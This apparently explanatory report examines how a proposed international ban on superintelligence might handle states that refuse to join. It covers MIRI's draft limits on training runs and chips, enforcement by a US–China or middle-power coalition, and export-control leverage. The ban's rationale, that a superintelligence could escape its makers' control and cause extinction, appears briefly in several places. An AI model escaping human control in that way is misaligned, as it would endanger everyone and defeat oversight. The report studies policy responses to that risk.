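# States that refuse to join a global ban on superintelligence: leverage, inducements and enforcement

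## What a ban would forbid and who might stay outside it

Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, though several companies say they intend to. A ban would be an international agreement to forbid its development and the work that leads to it, based on the fear that people could lose control of such a system and might not survive. No such agreement exists. In September 2026, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled another in the United States. Both bills would also commit their governments to seek a worldwide prohibition.

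A global ban has to account for governments that refuse to join, that leave, or that join and cheat. How much damage any of them could do depends first on what the ban forbids.

### Training runs, chip clusters and research

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would limit the size of training runs, the chips anyone may hold without monitoring, and some kinds of research.

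The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, that the chips perform. The draft forbids runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires inspectors' approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs need no permission. The upper limit is low, since training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Further training of existing models must stay under 10^23 FLOP.

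A cap on training would be easy to evade if anyone could gather chips in private, so the draft forbids clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100, a widely used chip specialised for training and running AI models. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full capacity, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in about two years.

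The limits on research are the most contentious part, and Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They favor the limits because a cap on computation alone would become less effective over time. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit would achieve what once took 81 times as much computation.

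The national bills define banned systems by what they could do. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the campaign group's draft of the British measure, covers any AI that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police. The draft would also make automating AI research a crime. The American bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), covers systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold, covering systems that match human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Some products on sale in 2026 arguably meet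 that threshold already.

These differences matter for holdouts because a government that dislikes the ban can say that its own project is something other than superintelligence. Scher and colleagues try to close this gap by presuming that any unauthorised development beyond the limits is an attempt at superintelligence.

Neither bill is likely to pass soon. The American one faces long odds in a Republican Congress. In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers backed Sobel's proposal, but the government called it the wrong approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November 2026, but according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill has little chance of going much further.

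### Why one state outside matters so much

Most treaties can work even if some states stay outside them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, has 191 parties, nearly every state in the world. Its five recognised nuclear powers undertake not to spread nuclear weapons, and all other members forgo them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, left and built them too. Four failures in half a century is still a respectable record, and people generally credit the treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down.

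Advocates of a superintelligence ban think that a single failure would be fatal, because a superintelligence that escapes its makers' control endangers every country at once, including those that kept the rules. A bomb in a new state's arsenal, by contrast, may never go off. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, applies this point to his own national bills, arguing in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that an American ban is worth little without a policy to stop development everywhere else. Scher and colleagues roughly estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might reach the existing frontier (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) in six months. If the United States and China both stopped but enforced nothing abroad, the next developer might take a couple of years. Nobody knows how far superintelligence lies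 beyond that frontier.

All of this rests on the premise that superintelligence could kill everyone, which many people reject. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, treats the scenario as a science fiction trope and argues that advanced AI is more likely to help against pandemics and asteroids than to destroy anyone. If that is right, a state outside the ban may gain a competitive advantage from better software, but it does not threaten other states' survival. A government that accepts this argument will see little reason to join.

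### Five ways of being outside

A party is a state that has accepted the agreement as legally binding, and a non-party is one that has not. A holdout is a non-party that refuses to join. Non-parties that are slow or unable to join require different remedies, so they are not counted as holdouts.

An open refuser publicly rejects the ban and intends to stay out. India and Israel have taken this position on the NPT for decades. For superintelligence, the obvious candidate in late 2026 is the United States. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence", although Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* judged from his remarks that he was using the word as a grander name for AI in general.

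Other states never get round to joining. Membership costs money, because someone has to locate the chips, host the inspectors and monitor neighbouring states. MIRI's Technical Governance Team expects small countries to hesitate most, because these costs are large relative to their economies and they start with less intelligence capacity. It proposes that richer members share the costs. A grant and some technical help would be enough to bring such a state in, so threatening it makes little sense.

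A haven rents out space to AI developers without building any AI of its own. The trade that grew up around American export controls on chips already works this way. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has legally used 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud company, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*. A state can host a frontier project this way with hardly any AI researchers of its own.

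A state might also join the ban and later withdraw, as North Korea did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Such a state could be in a much stronger position than North Korea was. The ban's founders would want the states with the most chips to join, so a state that withdraws may already have a stock of hardware that it could never have bought had it always stayed outside.

The hardest case to detect is a party that follows the rules at home but secretly does banned work through a non-party. Its government admits inspectors but funds a laboratory in a country where they have no access. From outside, the laboratory looks like any other operating there to avoid the ban. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects such arrangements to make covert programs more likely and to unravel the agreement by undermining trust among its members.

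### Which states could matter

Computing capacity is the best single guide to who could attempt superintelligence soon, and it is unevenly spread. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimated that in May 2025 about three-quarters of the world's AI chip cluster capacity was in the United States and 15% was in China. NDTV puts the European Union's share under 5%, which leaves between 5% and 10% for all other countries.

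The figures are uncertain. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) counted 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the EU, but estimated that its data covered only 10–20% of the world total. China's share can be roughly cross-checked. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 (the range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of all the computing power in the country. That implies a Chinese total of about 2 million, or 12% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives for the world, which is close to the other estimate.

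The American lead in AI data centres does not look temporary. China had three of the world's 60 largest in July 2026 (Liang, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, 2026). Companies' disclosed plans would give the United States 73% of capacity in 2030, measured by electrical power, with 5% in China and 3% in Britain (*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, 2026). The Chinese figure is probably too low, because it includes only what developers have made public.

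For several smaller countries, the table gives only the number of data centres, which La Nación's *Estos son los países que más albergan centros de datos* took from the Stanford index. This number is a poor proxy for capacity, since one giant site can have more than dozens of small ones combined.

| State | AI computing capacity | Place in chipmaking | Home-grown model developers | Nuclear weapons |
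|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 75% (2025) | designs most AI chips; some memory | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | yes |
| China | about 15% (2025) | trying to replicate every step | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI | yes |
| EU states | under 5% | Dutch firm ASML is sole maker of the most advanced printing machines | Mistral (France; new model in October 2026) | France only |
| United Kingdom | 523 data centres (2026 index); 3% of world power planned for 2030 | processor designs (Arm) | Google DeepMind, American-owned | yes |
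| Russia | 251 data centres (2026 index) | marginal | Sber, Yandex | yes |
| India | 153 data centres (2026 index) | design offices | Sarvam AI | yes, outside the NPT |
| Israel | part of the last 5–10% | design offices | AI21 Labs | yes, undeclared, outside the NPT |
| Gulf states | part of the last 5–10%, growing as hosts | buyers only | Technology Innovation Institute (UAE) | no |
| Japan | 222 data centres (2026 index) | equipment and materials | Sakana AI, Preferred Networks | no |
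| South Korea | part of the last 5–10% | most high-speed memory | LG, Naver | no |
| North Korea | negligible | none | none known | yes, left the NPT |

Only the United States and China combine large computing capacity with several frontier developers, and a ban would achieve little if either stayed out. Russia, India, Israel and North Korea have few chips, but their nuclear weapons would discourage others from using force against them. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea matter mostly for what they could sell to others. So does Taiwan, where TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Taiwan's disputed status would complicate signing a treaty, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound without joining, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

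### A formula for staying out

Whether a government stays out depends on what it hopes to gain from superintelligence and what it expects others to do about it. The inequality below is this report's own bookkeeping, and the numbers that follow are made up to show how it behaves. A state stays out if

r[(1 − q)G − qL] − S > I

where r is the state's chance of getting to superintelligence, q is the chance of disaster as its own leaders see it, G is the gain if all goes well, L is the loss if it does not, S is the penalties they expect for staying out, and I is the inducements to join.

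Suppose G is 100 and L is 1000. Leaders who put the chance of disaster at 5% value a finished superintelligence at 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1000, which is 45. If they are certain they can build it (r = 1), penalties and inducements must together be worth at least 45 to make joining worthwhile. If they think they have a one-in-five chance (r = 0.2), 9 is enough. Taking away a state's chips lowers r, so it can replace much of the very large inducement that would otherwise be needed.

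The left side turns negative, even before penalties, once q passes about 9%. This holds whatever r is, because r shrinks the bracket without changing its sign. Guesses at q fall on both sides of that threshold. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, while the writer in Persuasion would presumably put it near zero. The 9% figure itself is not reliable, because it would drop to 1% if the loss were ten times larger.

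A state with no prospect of building superintelligence has r close to zero, so it has no prize to give up by joining. If it still stays out, like a small country that never gets round to joining, the burdens of membership must outweigh the benefits, which makes I negative.

Most disputes about holdouts turn out to be disputes about one of these terms:

- Chip controls, the life of an embargo and limits on where AI researchers may work all bear on r. So does sabotage, which makes a project less likely to finish.
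- Sanctions and the threat of military force belong to S. Arguments over legal authority, and over whether Washington and Beijing would act together, are about how large an S a government has reason to expect.
- Access to supervised computing and trade preferences for members belong to I.

Optimists about a US–China coalition think the two powers could lower r and raise the other two for almost every state. Those who would start without the US and China need to show that middle-sized states could do the same with less leverage. Sceptics expect r to stay high in at least one state.

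The formula's most serious omission is other states' projects. Suppose a government is sure a rival will build superintelligence anyway, with the same 5% chance of disaster. It then faces that risk whether or not it joins the ban, so the term qL drops out of the comparison and the value of getting there first rises from 45 to 95. Worse, that value stays positive however dangerous the technology looks. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has indicated he is in the race because it would happen without him, and a head of government could reason the same way.

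G and L also leave out prestige and leaders' private interests. Both apply to the state as a whole, but the people who lobby its ministers may collect a large part of the gain. They would also never have to pay for the damage, a point the MIRI Technical Governance Team makes about AI companies outside a ban.

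## The case that a US–China coalition could bind everyone else

If the United States and China jointly paused but did not enforce the pause abroad, they would gain perhaps only a couple of years, according to the 2025 estimate given earlier. Scher and colleagues conclude that the two governments would have to restrain everyone else, and think they could do it.

The case rests on other states' limited access to AI chips. The United States and China hold about nine-tenths of the world's AI computing capacity. Most other countries with many advanced chips depend on at least one of the two for trade and technology, according to a follow-up post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team on states outside the agreement. Countries without such chips would have to buy them through a supply chain that the United States, China and their close allies control. The coalition would therefore only need to bring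 in the few states that could build a frontier system, or keep their projects too small to be dangerous.

Scher and colleagues make this claim only for a coalition whose leaders are already very worried about superintelligence. Abecassis, one of the draft's co-authors, compares such a coalition to the defensive military coalitions that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

### What members would owe and outsiders would lose

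Under Article I of the draft, every party gives up superintelligence at home and agrees to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against its development in non-party states. This second duty goes further than the nuclear powers' promise in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to spread nuclear weapons, but it is still light. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, published in May 2026, confirms that no party has to enforce the ban on outsiders. A member that wanted to avoid a quarrel with a holdout could keep trading with it in almost everything except advanced chips and the machines that make them.

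Article I also gives only parties the right to own or operate AI hardware that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. This restriction extends to property in countries that have not signed the agreement, and its legal basis is disputed.

Under Article III, an Executive Council made up of the United States and China would run the agreement. Council decisions would need both votes, and either member could also veto decisions by the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would track chips and adjust the limits on training. MIRI expects the council to consist of these two countries "initially and perhaps ultimately".

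An earlier version was much closer to a United Nations agency. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The draft treaty's council had 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states, and decided most matters by majority. All parties also had a vote in an annual conference. Scher and colleagues prefer the smaller council because an agreement that fewer governments control can change faster.

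The newer draft would cost a joining state less than the earlier version but give it less say. The two founders would pay the whole regular budget, whereas the earlier version charged every member. They could also amend the agreement without anyone else's consent, which the earlier version did not allow. A French company training a mid-sized model would need written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site. France or India might well refuse those terms even if it accepted the case for a ban. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that strong states will join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests, and they leave open who else might get a council seat.

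Article VI provides most of the leverage. Parties may sell AI chips to one another with a presumption of approval, while sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to non-parties face a presumption of denial. Even between parties, both council members must agree to each transfer of equipment. Chips are useful for only a few years, but a factory can make them for much longer, so a state that joined, built up an industry and then left could keep producing them.

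The article bars parties from selling a non-party any chip made on a 28-nanometre or more advanced process unless the Coalition Technical Body authorises and tracks the sale. This covers the processors in modern phones and laptops as well as AI chips, so the coalition could put pressure on a holdout's whole electronics industry, though the draft does not specify when it should.

A company in a holdout state could still rent computing power inside a member state, where inspectors would check what the chips were doing. Scher and colleagues say that members could also cut off access to this computing power and to AI models if they had to.

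Article X encourages parties to look for dangerous projects in non-party countries but does not require it. Scher and colleagues think a requirement is unnecessary because a government that believes superintelligence threatens its survival already has reason enough to spy. The draft's challenge inspections, which give access to a suspected site within 24 hours, bind only states that have accepted them. The council can only request information from a non-party. It would otherwise depend on satellites, intelligence agencies and defectors. The draft offers asylum to people who expose dangerous projects and to their families.

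A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice under Article XV. During that year it must hand over its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable under supervision. Scher and colleagues say they did not readily find terms this strict in earlier treaties. The terms would work on a state that left in good faith, but a government that left to race toward superintelligence would have a strong reason to keep its chips. If it kept them, the coalition would have to treat it like any other holdout.

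The paper mentions some stronger safeguards that the draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips. New chips could also require regular approval from several countries to keep working. Either safeguard would do more than a promise to cooperate, because it would not depend on the goodwill of the state that was leaving.

### One imagined holdout

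Suppose a rich, mid-sized country refuses to join the ban. It has 20,000 H100-equivalents, worth a little over $600 million at 2025 prices, and it hosts a company that wants to build superintelligence. It has no chip industry and no nuclear weapons.

The coalition would start with persuasion. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests offering access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, but the articles themselves promise only that a new member may keep its chips, and buy more, under supervision. If a country still refuses to join, Article VI cuts off its supplies.

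A holdout would still keep the chips it already has. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects such stocks to dwindle as chips wear out and become obsolete, but that takes years. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 20,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run at the draft's legal limit in about 14 hours. A run ten times larger, a size that about 30 models had exceeded by 2025, would take six days. Neither should produce superintelligence, since models of that size already exist. A run a thousand times the limit would take about 19 months. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence needs, so the coalition would not know how long it had to act.

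Finding the chips should be fairly easy. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure whether the services could find a stock scattered over 20 sites of 1,000 each. Knowing what the chips are doing is harder. Power use and heat give some clues from outside, but they think that reasonable assurance would probably take some mix of cameras, inspectors and monitoring devices in the chips, and a non-party need not accept any of these.

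The penalties listed in Article XII are trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would use them to push reluctant chip-owning states into joining. It would also ban imports of AI services from non-party countries. Otherwise, companies free of the ban's costs could undercut companies that bear them, and the undercut companies would lobby their governments to stay out of the ban.

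The article itself mentions sanctions only as steps that should come before protective actions. That is the draft's term for measures, up to military force, that stop a prohibited project, and they require credible evidence that someone is trying to develop superintelligence or is about to. Nothing in the draft provides for sanctions on a country that simply refuses to sign. Members could impose them under their own laws, but none would have to. Article XI lets the council call for sanctions, but only for violations by parties.

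The last item on the list is an appeal to the UN Security Council. Britain, France and Russia have vetoes there, as do the US and China, and any of those first three might be outside the ban.

If the company then starts a training run above the limit, the draft presumes that this is an attempt at superintelligence, which meets the main condition for protective action. If the country had only hidden its 20,000 chips from inspectors, the case would be less clear, because the presumption applies to unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits, not to owning unmonitored hardware.

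Any party may then act on its own judgement without a vote, and the draft does not specify who decides whether evidence is credible. The party could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. Force is supposed to be a last resort, but a party may skip the earlier steps in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". If the company can pass the legal limit overnight, a government that wants to act quickly could describe almost any case as time-sensitive.

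The attacker must publicly name its targets and state what would make it stop, as soon as security permits. It may not annex territory or try to change the government, and it must stop once the coalition certifies that the prohibited work has ended. Other parties promise not to treat a measured action as aggression, but the country under attack has made no such promise and may retaliate.

The Executive Council reviews every protective action afterwards and can penalise a party that went too far. But its decisions need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could presumably block a finding against itself, while smaller members could not. In practice, the two founders would have far more freedom to use force than anyone else, and their restraint would depend more on each other's reaction than on the agreement's text.

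This country would probably give in early, because it can neither replace its chips nor deter an attack. If it had nuclear weapons or a close ally on the Executive Council, the later steps would be much less certain.

The precedents cited on this point are mixed. The MIRI Technical Governance Team offers the response to North Korea as a good example of how to deal with a country that pursues forbidden technology. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher 2025) likewise suggests treating dangerous holdouts as pariahs. But North Korea built a bomb despite the penalties, as the commentary on the draft acknowledges, and Scher showed a map in his talk of countries that had violated the UN sanctions. If a single failure would be fatal, as some advocates say, enforcement would have to work better than it did against North Korea.

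### Would a state that understood the danger refuse?

Yudkowsky and Soares also make a separate argument, which implies that the coalition would seldom need to go this far. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another page on their book's website, argues that no nation would do so if it understood the threat. A government that expected superintelligence to kill everyone, including its own people, would gain nothing by rushing ahead and would want to help enforce a treaty. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even North Korea, which defied the world to get nuclear weapons, has not used them, because its leaders know that nobody would win.

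Proponents of this case think that people who expect some country to defect must have different odds in mind, such as a 95% chance of great wealth and power for whoever builds the AI and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They accept that some state might be reckless enough to take that bet, but they deny that the real odds are anything like it.

The formula in the previous section shows how much depends on this. With the made-up values used there, a finished superintelligence is worth 45 to leaders who put the risk of disaster at 5%. If they are nearly certain of disaster, it is worth close to minus 1000, and the coalition needs neither threats nor bribes to stop them from building it. (They might still leave others to pay for inspections, but a state that does this is a much smaller problem.)

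So Yudkowsky and Soares need leaders to share their estimate of the risk, and most experts do not. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. These figures are all much closer to the 95/5 gamble than to certain death.

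A 10% risk may not be enough to deter leaders. In the earlier example, the gamble stopped being worthwhile at about 9%, but that assumed leaders count the loss as ten times the gain. If they count it as only three times the gain, the gamble stays attractive until the risk reaches 25%, the top of Amodei's range. A dictator who expects to lose power anyway, or a government that thinks its own engineers are unusually careful, might accept even worse odds.

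Some developers, including Amodei, take the danger seriously and build anyway. Sam Altman of OpenAI once called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and his company is trying to build it. They may reason, as Musk does, that others would go ahead without them. If so, this supports the case for a US–China coalition. A credible halt by the two leaders would largely remove the excuse that a rival will get there first, so other governments would have less reason to race even before anyone threatened them.

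Yudkowsky and Soares do not rely on every country agreeing to a ban. They imagine that the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain believe their own survival depends on nobody building superintelligence, and say plainly that they will defend themselves against any attempt to build it. Even a leader who thought the technology was safe would then see that provoking the alliance was dangerous. They accept that enforcing the ban might lead to limited military action, or to war if the holdout escalated.

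This is a better argument than the first one, because only a handful of governments have to be convinced. The holdout's estimate of the risk from AI matters much less, as long as it takes the alliance's threats seriously. But the alliance's members must believe in the danger strongly enough to go to war over it. A government that puts the chance of extinction at 10% would be going to war to prevent a disaster that it thinks probably wouldn't happen. That could still be the right decision with all of humanity at stake, but voters and generals might not agree. If the holdout doubted that they would, it might continue developing superintelligence.

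### What the authors concede

The first weakness is that neither the United States nor China wants the agreement. In the abstract of their paper, published in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still wrote that the political will did not exist. MIRI replies that policies often lack political will until they suddenly gain it, and that a near miss or a surge of public concern could change minds quickly. That is possible, but it gives no reason to expect the change to come in time.

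The authors expect the ban to become harder to enforce with every year of delay, as better algorithms and hardware make dangerous projects cheaper and chips spread to more places. Scher also worries that a state with a year's warning of inspections might build a secret data centre before they begin. He adds that if AI systems come to do most AI research, tracking the relatively few leading researchers will no longer be enough. Inspectors would have to find out what existing models were being used for, which he expects to be much harder.

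MIRI's suggested route to the agreement does not fit well with this urgency. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations, secure communication channels and voluntary disclosures. They would then negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. Other countries would join next, and persuading holdouts would come last. Rivals may well need to build confidence in this order, but a future holdout could spend those years buying chips.

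A stricter agreement could require the world to dismantle its AI chips and the industry that makes them. Scher and colleagues note that a country that broke such a ban might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others ample time to intervene. They chose instead to let supervised chips keep running, because existing AI is useful and access to it gives states a reason to join. As a result, a member could turn against the ban with a large stock of hardware already on its territory.

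Scher and colleagues name countries outside the agreement and secret state projects inside it as two of the main threats to the agreement, and they say it is hard to predict how well enforcement would handle either. Their follow-up post describes how one could lead to the other. If a state tries to rush to superintelligence, members with their own chips would probably try to sabotage the effort. If they were not sure the sabotage would succeed, they might abandon the ban and join the race. A holdout could therefore destroy the agreement without building superintelligence, if the United States or China came to believe that it might.

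## The case for a coalition that starts without the superpowers

Scher and colleagues put the United States and China in charge of their draft because they consider the two countries' participation key to any AI agreement. So far neither government wants one. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers first ban superintelligence among themselves, then use their combined economic weight to bring the superpowers in. The most likely holdouts would then be the United States and China, which have about nine-tenths of the world's AI computing capacity.

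In this argument, a middle power is a state with significant economic or military strength but little chance of winning a race to superintelligence. Germany, Japan, Canada and India would qualify.

### Why a middle power might sign

The motive comes from a companion paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*. It assumes that once AI systems do most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow, and that the race then ends in one of three ways. One superpower may gain a decisive advantage over every other country. The AI may escape control and cause humanity to die out or permanently lose power. Or a superpower that sees itself falling behind may attack the leader's project and start a major war.

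A middle power does badly in all three. It could ally with one superpower and hope for the best, a strategy the paper calls "Vassal's Wager". Even if its patron won safely, the smaller country would have no recourse against anything the patron later did to it.

Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares' argument, this one can persuade a government that thinks extinction is unlikely. A Canadian minister might expect superintelligence to work perfectly and still not want Canada to be at Washington's mercy. But the argument depends on the leader's advantage growing until nobody can resist the leader. If progress levels off before AI can automate research, as the companion paper accepts it might, siding with a superpower could be quite a good choice.

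Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, says the United Arab Emirates gave up hopes of full technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI and a place in Stargate, an American data centre programme. It calls the UAE a valued partner rather than a vassal. A coalition would have to offer such a state something better, or convince it that the partnership will not last.

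### How the pressure would build

Members would accept the same limits they want others to accept. Amadori and colleagues suggest using Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft, which contain the rules on training runs, chips and research. The agreement would take effect only when its signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Until then, members could show willingness to join without giving up much or provoking anyone.

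Population is the harder condition to meet. On rough 2025 figures, the European Union has about 18% of world output but under 6% of the world's people. Adding Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia would still leave the population share below 10%. India alone has nearly 18%, so India and the EU together could just about start the agreement. Without India, the founders would need several other populous countries, such as Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil.

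Once the agreement was active, members would stop exporting AI-related hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of non-members' AI services. The import rule could hurt members the most. MIRI proposes a similar rule, but its coalition includes the United States and China, so members would keep access to the best models. Here both countries start outside the coalition, so a German company could lose most of the AI products that its foreign competitors use.

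The penalties would grow as a non-member pursued more dangerous research. Amadori and colleagues list tighter export controls, targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement would set out in advance which research triggers which penalty, and all members would act together so that the target could not retaliate against just one of them. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence by arguing that such research amounts to an armed attack. Few middle powers could threaten the United States or China with force, and those with nuclear weapons would risk their own destruction.

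The economic measures are meant to work by exploiting the rivalry between the superpowers. Suppose China, which has far fewer AI chips than the United States, decides that it will probably lose the race to superintelligence. By joining the coalition, it could direct the coalition's trade restrictions, along with its own, at the United States. The United States would then be much more isolated, but it would also have less reason to fear a Chinese superintelligence, because inspectors would be monitoring China's chips. Together, these changes could make joining the better choice for American leaders too.

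For this to work, China would have to believe that the coalition could stop the United States. Otherwise it would be giving up its own project while the Americans finished theirs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to challenge the common assumption that a pause must go against a state's own interests. It also notes that sceptics have pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose head announced a roadmap toward superintelligence in September 2025, with more than $53 billion of investment.

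Amadori and colleagues admit that the plan weakens with time. Once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach, it may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at total victory, and even complete isolation may not stop it. That point could be close. In November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

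### If the Netherlands cut off service

The coalition's strongest leverage is in chipmaking. Japan makes equipment, South Korea makes memory and, most importantly, the Dutch firm ASML uses German optics and lasers to build irreplaceable chip-printing machines. But all four countries depend on American components, customers and military protection.

If the Dutch government ordered ASML to stop servicing machines that print chips for American AI companies, the first effects would be in Taiwan, where TSMC prints AI chips on the same kind of machine it uses to print phone and server chips for the rest of the world. ASML would have to either trust TSMC to turn away its American AI customers or stop servicing whole factories, which would hurt everyone who buys from them. The factories could keep running for a while on the spare parts they had.

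American data centres would keep running during a Dutch cut-off. If the shares given earlier still hold, they contain roughly 13 million H100-equivalents. The imagined holdout in the previous section had 20,000 and needed 19 months for a training run a thousand times MIRI's legal limit. If the entire American stock could somehow work on a single run of that size, it would finish in about a day. The cut-off would slow the growth of this capacity, but it would come too late unless superintelligence needs far more computation.

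Washington could retaliate through its export rules, which cover many foreign-made goods that contain American parts or depend on American technology, even when both buyer and seller are foreign. ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so the US government could stop it from building more of those machines for anyone. That would also deprive American chipmakers of the machines, so Washington might first impose tariffs, restrict the American cloud services that Dutch ministries and companies use, or withhold spare parts for the Dutch air force's F-35s. It could also try to keep ASML's thousands of American employees working on machines in the United States.

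The Netherlands would probably lose this contest if it acted alone. Since 2019, under pressure from Washington, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China, and in 2023 it added controls on some older ones. These controls have already used up much of the coalition's chip leverage over China, so a new cut-off would mainly hurt the United States, which would see it as help for its rival.

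A united group of states might resist pressure better than one state alone. In January 2026, President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries, including the Netherlands, that opposed his claim to Greenland. He dropped the threat within days, after European governments refused to give way and discussed retaliation. The coalition that Amadori and colleagues propose would need the same solidarity, but for years and despite much greater losses.

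Washington could pressure the coalition's members one at a time, though, offering one an exemption from tariffs and threatening another with the loss of American troops. Japan and South Korea each host tens of thousands of those troops and are close to a nuclear-armed North Korea. Their governments may worry more about North Korea than about a superintelligence that does not yet exist. Heavy penalties for leaving the coalition would make a separate bargain less tempting, but they would also make governments more reluctant to join.

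The 20% rule does not solve this problem, because it counts people and money rather than control over chipmaking. India, Brazil and most of the EU could satisfy it without the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan. That coalition could still close its markets but could do little to affect the supply of chips.

Closing markets might be easier in any case. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for middle powers to offer access to their combined markets in return for safety testing and independent audits. Companies that need foreign customers might comply whatever their own government thought. But a government that wanted superintelligence for its army would care much less about lost sales, and a testing requirement is much weaker than a ban.

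### What middle powers have agreed so far

Political opinion has shifted toward cooperation without the United States. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called on democratic middle powers to work together against the breakdown of the world order (Emerson 2026, *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and why this has become a global necessity*). But the middle powers' joint statements on AI contain no ban or penalties.

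In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain signed a declaration on military AI, but the United States and China did not. The signatories agreed to 20 non-binding principles, such as human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. Around 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a more modest document at the earlier summits, Asia Financial reported. Some governments disliked the more concrete text, and several people at the summit said that tension between the United States and Europe had made others hesitate. The result is discouraging for the middle-power plan, since these countries only had to sign a declaration.

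South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands signed without the United States. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear ending up more restricted than their adversaries.

The larger effort came at the United Nations in September, when Finland and Norway led a statement first signed by leaders from 20 countries and the head of the European Commission. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls for mandatory testing before companies release models, shared reporting of serious incidents, and work toward an international institution that could verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses dangerous thresholds. Such an institution could one day help enforce a ban. But the statement does not call for a slowdown or a pause, and its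 organisers said they wanted to focus on managing risks, according to Báo Mới's *22 quốc gia kêu gọi giữ trí tuệ nhân tạo*.

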